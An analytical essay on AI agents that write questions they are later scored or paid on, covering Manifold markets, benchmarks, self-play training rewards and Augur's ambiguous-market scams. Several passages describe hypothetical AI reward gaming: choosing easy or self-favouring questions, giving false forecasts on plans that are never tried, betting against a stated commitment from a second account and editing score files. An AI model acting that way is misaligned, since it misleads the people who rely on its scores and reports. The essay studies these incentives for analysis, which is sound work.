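# When AI agents write the questions they are later scored or paid on

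## The parts of a scored question and who controls them

A scored question is one whose official answer determines who gains or loses something, such as exam marks, money on a prediction market, a rank among AI models, or a reward that alters a model during training. The question author, who may be a person, a firm or an AI system, chooses the topic, wording, difficulty and deadline, names the sources that count, and sets the rule for deciding the answer. Authoring power is control over these choices before anyone answers. Schools and examination boards keep this power from candidates. But AI agents (programs built around a language model that act over many steps with little human direction) now sometimes write questions on which they later earn a score or money. An agent in that position can gain from how it writes the question as well as from answering it well.

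### A market that an AI agent wrote and bet on

Manifold is a website where anyone can open a market on a future event and others bet on it in a play currency called mana (Ṁ). In early 2026 an AI agent called Terminator2 opened a market, *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio*, on whether any AI agent would earn more than 10% on its prediction-market bets by 31 December 2026. Terminator2 says it runs on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, wakes about every 20 minutes to trade and post, and receives "occasional direction" from the human who built it.

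The market would resolve YES if some agent made its own betting decisions, held positions in at least ten markets, earned more than 10% on its investment and had a publicly checkable track record. Terminator2 would decide the outcome itself, choosing YES if there was "credible evidence", such as a bet history or a blog post, and NO otherwise. It then bought Ṁ10 of YES and explained in a comment that it had opened the market at 45% and thought other agents could meet these conditions, even if it couldn't itself.

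Other traders pushed the price above 80%. One asked whether a bot called Dagonet had already qualified. Terminator2 answered that Dagonet's balance mixed trading profit with loans and bonuses, and that someone would have to show that the bot, rather than its owner, made the decisions. On 11 February an automatic summary of Terminator2's comments was added to the market's description as a clarification of the rules. Under the clarification, a growing balance would not be enough; the evidence had to show trading profit on invested capital.

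There is no evidence that the agent cheated. It disclosed in the description that it ran a portfolio of 12 positions and had "skin in the game", and it announced its bet. The clarification made YES harder to establish, so if anything it worked against the agent's position. The sums were tiny, and nobody can turn mana into cash.

By early June 2026, Accrue's *(AGENT) Claudius Maximus*, an aggregator's list of the agent's markets under its display name, showed this market as resolved, with 14 traders and a price of 94%. The list doesn't show the outcome or who decided it. The written rule allowed a NO only after the deadline, so an early decision points to YES. That answer may well have been right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the blogger's meeting with a startup founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months,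 though his claim is not the public track record that the rule required.

### How a YES/NO contract trades and pays

A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the resolution (the official decision) is YES, and nothing if it is NO. A NO share does the reverse. The price of a YES share therefore lies between 0 and 1, and traders read it as a probability. Someone who pays *p* for a YES share and believes the chance of YES is *q* expects to gain *q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p*, which simplifies to *q* − *p*. In Manifold's example, a share costs 50 cents when the true chance is 60%, so the buyer makes 10 cents on average.

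On many exchanges, a buyer needs another trader to take the other side. Manifold fills what it can of an order this way, and an automated market maker, a program that raises its price as people buy, fills the rest. Traders can also sell early. Someone who bought at 45% can sell at 88% without waiting for the question to resolve, so an author who holds shares can profit from anything that moves the price in its favor, including its own comments.

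Terminator2's Ṁ10 bet at 45% buys about 22 shares, so it could win roughly Ṁ12. Writing the question may have been worth more. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* sets the creator's bonus at Ṁ5 for each of the first 50 traders, so a dozen traders would bring in Ṁ60. However, the guidance lets staff withhold this bonus from "self-referential" markets, and Terminator2 called this one the most self-referential thing it does. The creator also pays a fee to open the market, which goes into the pool that others trade against, and should expect to lose part of it. These terms give an author a reason to write questions that attract many traders, which an author can do without being dishonest.

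### What the author decides

An agent that writes a question can choose a topic it expects to know more about than its counterparties, or one whose outcome it can affect. In *The Observer Trades*, Terminator2 (2026) reported a 413% return after 18 days of trading and called itself "the existence proof" for its market, but conceded that such a short run on a small portfolio was weak statistical evidence. It also had a market on whether an AI agent would find and report a new software vulnerability by the end of the year. It held NO, and observed that finding and reporting one itself would settle the question against its bet. CalibratedGhosts, another Manifold account run by AI agents, opened a market on when Anthropic would release its next large Claude model.

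Wording can change the odds a great deal even when the topic is the same. An earlier Manifold market also concerned profitable bots, but it required profit on *random* one-month markets by December 2024. It drew 253 traders and resolved NO. Terminator2's question let the agents choose their own markets and required only one agent to succeed. If ten agents trade with no skill and each has a 20% chance of finishing 10% up by luck, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This effect can arise without anyone planning it, and a trader who reads the rule closely can account for it. Terminator2 records losing Ṁ12.53 on someone else's market after misreading the rule, because it took "new Claude model" to mean one particular model when any new one counted.

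Below the headline are the resolution criteria, which define the events that count as YES or NO, and the sources used to decide the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power by a given date. The market counted his resignation or detention, but also his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", with a consensus of credible reporting as the source. That wording leaves unclear whether it would count if he missed a meeting because he was stuck in a lift for half an hour. No author can foresee every such case, and traders on the large exchanges have disputed them with large sums at stake. Terminator2's "credible evidence" is looser still, since it doesn't specify who must find the evidence credible.

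A deadline matters most in questions of the form "will this happen by a given date", where every extra month can only raise the chance of YES. It also lets the author wait before deciding. When the trader brought up Dagonet, Terminator2 replied that the date left time for clearer evidence. This was a reasonable answer, and it also left the decision with Terminator2.

Authors can still change a question after people have bet on it, by clarifying it. Manifold expects creators to clarify vague criteria, and traders would be worse off if an author refused to answer questions. But each clarification changes the terms of shares people already own. An author with shares can favour its own side by choosing which ambiguity to settle, and when. Terminator2's clarification did not favour its own side, but Manifold had no rule requiring it to trade before clarifying or to clarify before trading.

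### The power to declare the answer

The resolver decides a question's outcome, and Manifold deliberately gives that role to the question's author in most cases. *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold* argues that platforms that insist on objective criteria end up with narrow questions, whereas a creator's own judgment can settle something like whether he will enjoy moving to Miami. This does widen the range of questions, but it also makes traders worry that a creator will resolve a question falsely. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes a human creator, Quinesweeper, who placed growing orders for YES in his own first market. Other traders feared that he would declare YES whatever happened, and Manifold had to assure them that its staff would correct a false resolution.

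Manifold's instructions to its moderators show how far that protection goes. If everyone agrees that a resolution contradicts the criteria, a moderator may correct it and warn the creator. If the creator's reading is defensible, "even if poorly", the moderator may comment but must leave the decision alone. A creator who profits heavily from an ambiguous resolution gets a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. For fraud or a repeat offence, moderators impose the correct answer where one exists and otherwise order an annulment, which cancels the market and returns the stakes. Moderators can therefore do most where the criteria are clear, and the creator decides how clear to make them. Vague criteria leave more to the creator's judgment, which a dishonest creator can exploit.

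Authors can give up part of this power. The creator of another Manifold market, about serious damage to a major company from an AI agent's work, kept full discretion over the answer but promised not to trade. Traders can also limit how much they risk on an author who resolves the question. Terminator2, which held both roles in its own market, once found that it had Ṁ960 spread over ten answers in a single market, all dependent on one creator's judgment. It has since capped its stake at Ṁ300 per market.

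### Benchmarks and training rewards

A benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. Developers run several models on it to compare them, and the score is often the share of correct answers. *Futurex Online* is a set of forecasting questions, each with a closing time and a level from 1 to 4. It includes questions that close between 19 and 25 August 2026. One of these asks for the exact revenue that Keysight will report for its third fiscal quarter, and the model must give the figure in millions of dollars, without units. A benchmark has most of the same parts as a Manifold market, under other names.

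Unlike a market, a benchmark rewards models with rank and reputation, and buyers may choose a model based on its score. A benchmark also has no market price. A trader who distrusts a market's criteria can stay out or demand better odds, but a model being tested has to answer whatever the author wrote. If a question happens to suit one model, that model's score rises without anyone having bet against it.

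In reinforcement learning with an automatic reward, developers train a model by giving it a task, such as a mathematics problem or a program to write, which it attempts several times. A verifier, often a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs a set of tests, scores each attempt 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

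One common method scores each attempt at a task 1 for success or 0 for failure, then subtracts the average score of the group. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Whether the model learns from a task therefore depends on the task's difficulty, and some developers now let the model set that difficulty by writing its own tasks. A faulty verifier does harm even when the model doesn't intend to exploit it, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored a 1.

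### Author, answerer, resolver

All these settings have three roles. The author writes the question and its rule, the answerer responds or bets, and the resolver declares what was correct. Several parties can share a role. For example, a person who opens a market may already use a model to help draft the question, since Manifold offers AI assistance with drafting, according to its *Prediction Market Thoughts part 3*. The settings differ most in how many roles one party can hold at once.

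| Setting | Author | Answerer | Resolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human exam | Teacher or examination board | Students | Teacher or markers, usually with a marking scheme |
| Exchange-listed market | Usually the exchange | Traders | Exchange staff (Kalshi) or a vote of token holders (Polymarket) |
| Manifold market | Any user, including an AI agent | Traders, with the author free to join | The author, subject to moderators |
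| Benchmark that a model writes | A model, on its developers' instructions | Models under test, sometimes the author too | An answer key, a program or a judging model |
| Self-play training | The model as proposer of tasks | The same model, or a copy, as solver | A verifier: a program or a model |

Few people object when a teacher both writes and marks an exam, because the teacher does not take it. There is more reason for concern when whoever writes a question also answers it, and more still when they also resolve it. Terminator2 held all three roles in its market, although other people also answered and moderators could intervene.

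Law and business practice keep the roles more separate on exchanges in the United States. It's Not Gambling's *The Right to Ask a Question*, a commentator's blog post, describes how these exchanges list new contracts. An exchange can certify to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator, that a contract complies with the law and list it after one business day, or it can ask for the regulator's approval, which takes 45 days or more. Either way, the exchange is responsible for the contract and may not list one that is easy to manipulate.

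That separation could weaken. A Polymarket employee quoted in the same post said in 2026 that "permissionless market deployment and creator fees" would come next, which would let users write real-money questions and earn from them. The blogger argues that to satisfy the American rules, Polymarket would have to remove creators' incentive to resolve questions incorrectly, perhaps by leaving the resolution to data feeds or an AI model.

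## The argument that an author who also answers can manipulate the result

The argument that an author who also answers can earn more than its answers deserve has four premises:

1. The author can choose among several questions that look alike to everyone else.
2. It knows more than they do about how each one will resolve.
3. It gains from the resolution, through a score, a payment or a reward in training.
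4. Others cannot cheaply check what the wording will count as YES or as correct.

If all four premises hold, the author can pick the question on which its private knowledge is worth most, and everyone else will read the result as if it came from an ordinary question. It can do this without giving a false answer or breaking a rule. Its gain is the difference between what it earns on its own questions and what the same skill would earn on questions from someone with no stake. Each premise is open to objection.

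### Objections to the premises

Suppose an author has ten draft questions that others would all price at 50%, and has useful private information about only one of them. Someone choosing at random would ask that question a tenth of the time, while the author can ask it every time. Traders can draw inferences from an interested author's choice of question. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) uses the similar example of a drug company that runs clinical trials to persuade a regulator. A regulator that knew which trials the company could have run might learn something from the one it chose. But traders see only the published question, not the other nine drafts, so they can't tell how unusual the choice was, and an AI agent can produce hundreds of drafts with little effort.

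Traders who suspect that a question's author knows more than they do can refuse to bet, an option that models taking a benchmark don't have. Economists have formal results about such refusals, known as no-trade theorems. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) explains that a rational trader facing rational opponents should treat the market price as at least as informative as its own belief, and so bet nothing. The paper adds that people trade anyway.

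Everyone may also know that the author stands to gain, and discount its questions for that reason. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow show that discounting doesn't always protect the other side. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert, but must report the results honestly. If his investigation always reveals whether the defendant is guilty, the judge convicts 30% of the time.

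He does better with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. It implicates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants. Half of those are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. She is right 70% of the time, as often as if she had ignored him and acquitted everyone.

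The prosecutor can make this kind of gain despite starting out knowing no more than the judge. The gain requires the judge to face a yes-or-no choice, where a small shift in belief can flip the decision. A buyer who takes whichever model tops a benchmark faces the same kind of choice. But if a trader just offers less as confidence falls, an author can't profit on average from persuading that trader unless the author knows more.

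Reputation may restrain an author who writes many questions, because traders can avoid one whose questions keep resolving in its favor. But detecting that pattern takes a long record. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark that scores AI agents on Polymarket markets, calculates that it takes about 350 resolved questions to detect a forecaster's modest edge over the market price, and about 1,400 to detect an edge half that size. Even a clear edge might come from forecasting skill rather than from having written the questions, and an author with a bad reputation can often open a new account.

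Counterparties can profit by reading a question's wording carefully, and language models have made careful reading easier. The nearest evidence on how well traders correct one another comes from a price manipulation experiment on 817 Manifold markets, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets to raise prices by five percentage points in some randomly chosen markets and lower them by five in others, and left the rest alone. Prices returned only part of the way, and the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to move. A slanted rule probably takes at least as much work to correct, since a trader has to interpret the rule before pricing it. However closely traders read a question, they can't learn from the text what the author privately knows about the answer.

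### The mathematics of choosing a question

Forecasting platforms and benchmarks often use a proper scoring rule, which is a rule under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where YES counts as 1 and NO as 0. Lower is better. If the true chance of YES is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

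(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give a short proof. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero when the forecaster knows the true chance and reports it. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so only a different question can lower it. It equals 0.25 when the chance is 50% and 0.0475 when it is 95%. An author rewarded for a low average Brier score therefore has an incentive to write questions whose answers are nearly certain. If it has answered ten questions with even chances and then adds ten at 95%, its expected average falls from 0.25 to about 0.15, although it is no better at forecasting.

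Human forecasters have long had a weaker version of this option, because they can choose which of a platform's questions to answer, while an author can write easy ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that someone with an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) should skip every question whose chance lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if they know that chance exactly. For example, a forecaster who averages 0.16 should skip questions between 20% and 80%.

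Researchers also use these scores as rewards in training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports training language models on 7,076 questions about news events. In the test set, 28.5% of questions resolved YES, so a forecaster who answered "28.5%" every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.204. The model rewarded on its Brier score reached 0.165. It didn't write the questions, but if it had, it could have earned the same reward by choosing questions that resolved the same way more often.

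One remedy is to adjust scores for question difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes how ForecastBench, a continuously updated forecasting benchmark, did this until March 2026 by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. It has since moved to a rescaled version. Under such a rule, an author gains nothing from writing questions that everyone finds easy, but it can still gain from questions that are easier for it than the estimate suggests.

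The incentive is similar when the reward is the author's gain over a market price *m*. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. If the author's belief *p* is correct and it reports honestly, its expected gain over the market is

*p* ln(*p*/*m*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *p* and *m*, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when the author agrees with the market. At *p* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.5, it is 0.082 nats, the unit used when the logarithm is natural.

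The same quantity gives the growth rate of a trader's money under the Kelly criterion, a rule for betting the share of one's wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. Under the formulas in Beygelzimer and colleagues, a trader that puts the chance of YES at 70% when the price is 50% stakes 40% of its wealth, which is then multiplied by 1.4 after YES and by 0.6 after NO. Over many such bets, its wealth grows by about 8.6% per bet.

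| Author's belief | Market price | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log gain over the market (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 95% | 94% | 0.0475 | 0.0009 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.082 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.0475 | 0.495 |

An author judged by its Brier score does equally well from any question it is 95% sure of, whatever the market price, but one paid for its gain over the market needs a question on which it is nearly sure and other traders have no idea. All these figures assume that the author's belief is right. According to *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020), a Kelly trader's wealth grows only if its estimates are closer to the truth than the market's prices, so an overconfident author can lose money on the questions it picks.

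### What authoring power is not

Besides writing the question, there are other ways to get an undeserved score, and they call for different remedies.

An author who also answers can manipulate the result by changing the event the question is about. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price after five minutes was at or above its starting price. After the contract launched in February 2026, net orders for Bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, jumped by about 50% in the ten seconds before each close. The jump was about 3.9 times as large in cycles when the contract was near even as in other cycles. In those close cycles, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that someone was pushing the price rather than trading on news.

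The researchers then looked at the roughly 1,600 cycles with the most unusual late orders. When those orders went against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal cycles. Over two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in these cycles and retail traders lost $7.6 million. The researchers picked out the 821 accounts by their profits and did not observe anyone's intent, so the total may include some traders who were lucky.

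Polymarket, not these traders, wrote the contract, and its choice of rule affected whether pushing the price was worthwhile. On its 15-minute contract, late orders rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle on an average price, soon calculated over the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. Dai and colleagues identified 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in manipulated cycles during the 79 days before the change. The same accounts made $8,000 in an equal period afterwards. Past winners tend to do worse later anyway, so this comparison probably overstates the effect, but the burst of late orders largely disappeared too. An author who planned to trade could choose a short deadline and a single closing price because they make the result easy to manipulate.

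Corrupting the resolver changes neither the question nor the event. Someone who bribes or threatens the person who declares the answer can win the payout even when the question is clear. An author who also resolves the question, as Terminator2 did in its own market, doesn't need to bribe anyone, but declaring a false answer is still a separate act from writing the question.

An agent might instead alter its recorded score, for example by editing the score file. Sempere and Lawsen describe a related trick on platforms that rank forecasters against each other. A forecaster opens puppet accounts and uses them to make bad forecasts on the questions she answered, which raises her relative score.

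Finally, an answerer can exploit a flaw in a question that someone else wrote. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives an example from tests that ask a model to "forecast" events that have already happened. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and researchers put the question to a model in 2025 because the answer is now known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a YES could not be known yet, and a model that knows the date of the test can deduce that the answer is NO. The model gains even though it did not write the question and the person who did had not planned the flaw.

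### The nearest earlier idea in machine learning

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. The paper also distinguishes an incentive that is merely present, because some behaviour would raise the score, from one that training reveals, so that the learner picks up the behaviour.

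In one of their tests, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them is a mistake, but it makes the other easier to predict next time. Under ordinary training, programs did not learn to exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the mistake, although the measure of success had not changed. In a simulated news service, population-based training made predictions more accurate and also changed the mix of users faster. The researchers built such shifts into the simulation, so it can't show how common they are in practice.

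Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating programs between copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. This worked well in the small tests but failed in the news simulation.

An author that answers its own questions has more direct control than a recommender, because it writes its next input and doesn't depend on how users react. But these experiments have no counterparties or resolution criteria, so they cover the incentive to make one's own task easier and leave out how wording can mislead other people.

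A larger body of later work studies performative prediction, in which predictions influence what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, in which a model finds patterns, from steering, in which its predictions push people towards some outcome. They also review "performative power", a measure of how far a platform can steer its participants. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can shape outcomes and still be calibrated, meaning, for example, that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A good calibration record therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster did not influence the events. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, researchers look for algorithms that perform well on the data those algorithms bring about. In the typical examples,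 which are credit scores, share prices and elections, the question is fixed and the prediction changes the outcome, whereas an author can change the question without affecting the outcome.

### Deliberate manipulation, learned behaviour and bias

Manipulation ordinarily means that an author, or the firm behind it, deliberately picks a question because of what it will gain. But a model can also learn from reward alone to write questions that favour it. The programs tested by Krueger and colleagues had no plan, and training kept the copies that scored well.

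Bias can make questions easy even when nobody gains from it. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of a set of yes/no questions that other researchers had generated from news reports. News reports cover events that happened more than events that didn't, which can leave clues to the answers in the questions. Similarly, a model may write questions about whatever its training data covered best, without any reward for doing so.

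Experimenters can try to tell these cases apart by changing what is at stake. If an agent writes fairer questions once it learns that only others will answer them, that points to a deliberate choice, though training could also have taught it to behave differently in the two situations. A habit that comes from reward should be stronger after the relevant training than before it, and may persist when the agent has nothing to gain. Plain bias should appear even in models that were never rewarded for writing questions. The cases can also overlap, because training will reinforce any bias that raises the score. The distinction matters because a penalty may deter an agent that plans to cheat but won't remove a bias that the agent doesn't know it has.

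### Two hard cases

An agent that specialises in shipping might write a market on how many containers a large port will handle next quarter, name the port's published figure as the source, and disclose that it will trade. It would know more than most traders and stand to gain, but anyone could check the wording and allow for its expertise. Although it would earn more this way than on a neutral author's questions, calling this manipulation would condemn most well-informed trading, which prediction markets depend on.

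The same question is a bigger problem in a general forecasting benchmark, where readers may take the specialist's high score as evidence of general skill. Even if the question is clearly worded, the result can mislead readers who don't know who chose the questions and how.

An agent that writes a question about its own future conduct also controls the outcome. If it asks whether it will publish ten reports by June, forecasts 100% and then publishes them, it gets a perfect Brier score of 0. The score is evidence that the agent keeps its commitments, but it doesn't measure forecasting skill. Someone who wanted the reports may be content with that. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points to research on "principal-aligned" scoring rules, which reward forecasters for actions that benefit the person who set up the scoring. In an ordinary market, though, the agent could announce that it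 will finish, wait for the price to rise, bet NO from another account and stop at nine reports. Terminator2's market on profitable agents was partly a question about its own conduct, since its trading could have helped to settle it.

An agent can also manipulate the result when it forecasts how several plans would turn out and someone then adopts the plan with the highest forecast. Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has a 5% chance. If the agent is honest, plan A goes ahead and the agent expects a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. If it claims that plan A has only a 1% chance and forecasts plan B honestly, plan B goes ahead and the agent expects a score of 0.0475. Nobody discovers the false forecast for plan A because that plan is never tried.

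*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that when decision makers always choose the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest in every case. Choosing partly at random can restore the incentive, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that someone must then sometimes carry out a plan that the forecasts rate as worse.

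## Markets written to be ambiguous: the Augur cases

The clearest attempts to make money from a question's wording took place on Augur, a prediction market platform on the Ethereum blockchain. Shen (2018), in *Ethereum-Based Blockchain Betting Platform Augur Just Launched*, reported its opening on 9 July 2018 and noted that users could create bets on anything. They bet in ether, Ethereum's currency, which can be sold for cash. Over the following months, some markets appeared with text that contradicted itself. The evidence suggests that one author wrote most of them and made them contradictory on purpose.

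### How Augur decided an answer

Augur had no staff to resolve markets. A market's author chose the question, its end time and its source, and named a "designated reporter", who could be the author, to declare the outcome. Anyone who held Augur's token, Reputation (REP), could then dispute that report by staking REP on a different outcome. Holders who staked on the losing side lost their stake, most of which went to those who had backed the final answer. As a last resort, REP split into rival versions, and each holder had to pick one. Such splits are rare, but The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question* describes one in 2026 over a market tied to NASA's Artemis II mission.

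REP holders could also declare a market invalid. *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2019), the white paper for the platform's second version, tells them to do so when a question is ambiguous or subjective, or when nobody knows the answer by the end date. In the first version, an invalid market paid the same amount on every share. If there were three possible outcomes, each share paid a third of its full value, whatever its owner had paid for it.

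Manifold returns traders' stakes in this situation, but Augur's developers said they could not. crystalballbe's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a community guide, explains why with an example. Alice puts up 100 ether, receives 100 YES shares and 100 NO shares, and sells the NO shares to Bob for 30. Bob sells them to Carol for 50 and leaves with his profit. Alice has now paid 70 ether and Carol 50, but the market holds only 100, so it can't refund them both. The crypto exchange Binance argued in 2019 that Augur could at least refund people who still held the shares they had originally bought, since the blockchain records what they paid, but that would not have helped Carol, who had bought hers from Bob.

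### The ether market of March 2019

Traders in one market bet on the price of ether at the end of March 2019, with three possible answers: under $100, $100 to $1,000, or above $1,000. The market's details specified the price "at end of day March 31st, 2019 UTC", but the market closed six hours too early, at 17:59 UTC. Under Augur's rules, REP holders could call it invalid because nobody could know the answer when it closed.

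Binance described how the author could profit. The author includes one answer that looks almost certain and another that looks absurd, then trades between several of their own accounts to make the market look busy. Augur had so little trading that this could make the market one of the most visible on the site. The author then offers shares in the likely answer at a price that looks like a bargain but is well above a third of the full payout. If REP holders rule the market invalid, each share pays only that third, and the buyers lose money even though they were right about ether.

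Trading in this market exceeded 4,000 ether. According to Binance, buyers of the middle range had put in nearly twice as much as the other side, which implies an average price of just under two-thirds of the full payout. An invalid ruling would have cost them about half their money and roughly doubled the other side's. Binance published these figures before REP holders had ruled, so they show only what the scheme could earn. The trading volume overstates how much outsiders had at risk, because it includes any trades the market's author made with themselves.

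An author could also profit from the ambiguity by spreading doubts about the market, buying shares in the likely answer cheaply from worried traders, and then having the designated reporter declare that answer correct. In the ether market, the reporter had staked only 0.593 REP, worth a little over $5.

### What the scheme paid

Suppose a market has *N* possible outcomes. An author can pay 1 for a full set, which contains one share of each outcome, and sell the share in the obvious outcome at a price *s*. If the market is invalid, the remaining *N* − 1 shares pay 1/*N* each, and the author's profit is

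*s* + (*N* − 1)/*N* − 1 = *s* − 1/*N*.

If REP holders uphold the obvious outcome, the remaining shares are worthless and the author loses 1 − *s*. Ignoring fees, the author breaks even when the chance of an invalid ruling is

(1 − *s*)/(1 − 1/*N*).

| Sale price of the obvious outcome | Number of outcomes | Profit per set if invalid | Loss per set if upheld | Break-even chance of invalidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
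| 0.6 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 15% |

Adding an absurd third outcome helps the author by cutting the buyer's payout after an invalid ruling from a half to a third. The sale price matters much more. At 0.6, the author needs REP holders to rule the market invalid most of the time, but at 0.9 an invalid ruling about one time in seven is enough. Buyers who are sure of the answer will pay more, which makes the scheme cheaper to attempt. They may well be right about the event, but they mistakenly treat the purchase as a bet on ether alone, when it also depends on how REP holders read the rule.

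Buyers who read the rule can do the same arithmetic. If they think there is a 30% chance of an invalid ruling and are otherwise certain of the answer, a share in that answer is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.8 to them, so 0.9 is too high a price.

### The House market of 2018

The question in an earlier market was "Which party will control the House after 2018 U.S. Midterm Election?" Just before the vote, the market held about $727,000 in ether, according to CoinDesk's *US Elections Push Augur's Total Ether Bets Over $2 Million* (2018). The Democrats won the election, but the market closed in December, before the new House sat in January, so the Republicans still had their majority on the closing date.

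According to the crypto blogger Sheng, the market's author reported "Republicans" on those grounds. Gerard (2018), a critic of the industry, quoted the author in *Augur election bet, Po.et cuts staff, BCTerminal sues The Block* as "truly sorry for any damage to traders" that the ambiguity had caused. REP holders who disagreed staked enough to change the result to "Democrats", and others changed it back. Sheng counted four reversals in the first month. Under Augur's formula, when two answers keep displacing each other, each reversal soon requires about twice the stake of the one before, so defending a bad answer becomes expensive.

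People who had sold Democratic shares after the election hoped that REP holders would settle on "Republicans", which would have earned the sellers more than an invalid ruling. The shares would then have paid nothing, and someone who had sold at 0.9 would have kept the full 0.9. At that price, a seller needed only a 10% chance of a "Republicans" ruling to break even. The bet failed because the REP holders eventually settled on "Democrats", the answer that fit how nearly everyone had understood the question.

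The community guide told REP holders to apply a market's written terms over its evident meaning, even when they knew the market was a scam. In one such scam, the market's author named a website they controlled as the official source, then posted a false result there after people had bet on an outcome that looked certain. crystalballbe argued that if REP holders began to judge which sources were honest, scammers would build more convincing sites, holders would disagree about them, and traders could no longer predict how any market would end. This is a reasonable argument for consistency, but it lets an author who plants a trap in the text count on REP holders to enforce it, although the House market shows that they didn't always do so in practice.

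### One author or many

In March 2019 a Reddit user complained that scammers were gaming Augur with "very subtle" mistakes in their markets, such as bad English, and that the platform had become unusable. Joey Krug, one of Augur's founders, called this "kinda fake news". CryptoGlobe's *Augur Is Being Gamed by Malicious Actors Placing Bets on Impossible Outcomes* (2019) reproduces a tweet in which he said that one person had created almost all the purposefully confusing markets and that one person or address accounted for the activity on them.

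In BreakerMag's *Core Developer Says Augur’s Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam* (2019), Krug estimated from memory that 95% of the misleading markets had a problem with their closing date rather than their language. He named a repeat offender who went by "Poyo-Poyo" and apparently claimed to have written the ether market. On Reddit, Poyo-Poyo had called that market "clearly invalid" and asked why people were still making offers. The same Ethereum address had opened a market that closed on 3 September 2018 but was about ether's price at the end of that month.

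Krug told The Next Web, in *Cryptocurrency platform Augur can’t fix ‘invalid market’ scam without huge update* (2019), that the ether market was only the second popular one with this flaw. The other was the House market, which he said came from the same address. As a founder, he had an interest in playing the problem down, but other evidence fits his account. Binance found that the March market's creator had already opened one for the end of April with a similar mismatch. A single wrong closing time could be a mistake, and Binance found some flawed markets with no sign of bad intent. But someone who repeats the error after publicly saying that it makes a market invalid is almost certainly doing it on purpose.

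If Krug was right, few people lost money to the scheme. But a single author cast doubt on two of the platform's most popular markets, and other traders began opening markets on whether existing ones were valid.

### Why the deposit failed

Augur already required anyone who created a market to pay a validity bond, a deposit they lost if REP holders ruled the market invalid. Krug admitted the bond was too small to deter anyone. It was supposed to rise as invalid markets became more common, but a bug kept it from rising fast enough, and the developers could fix the bug only by releasing new contracts.

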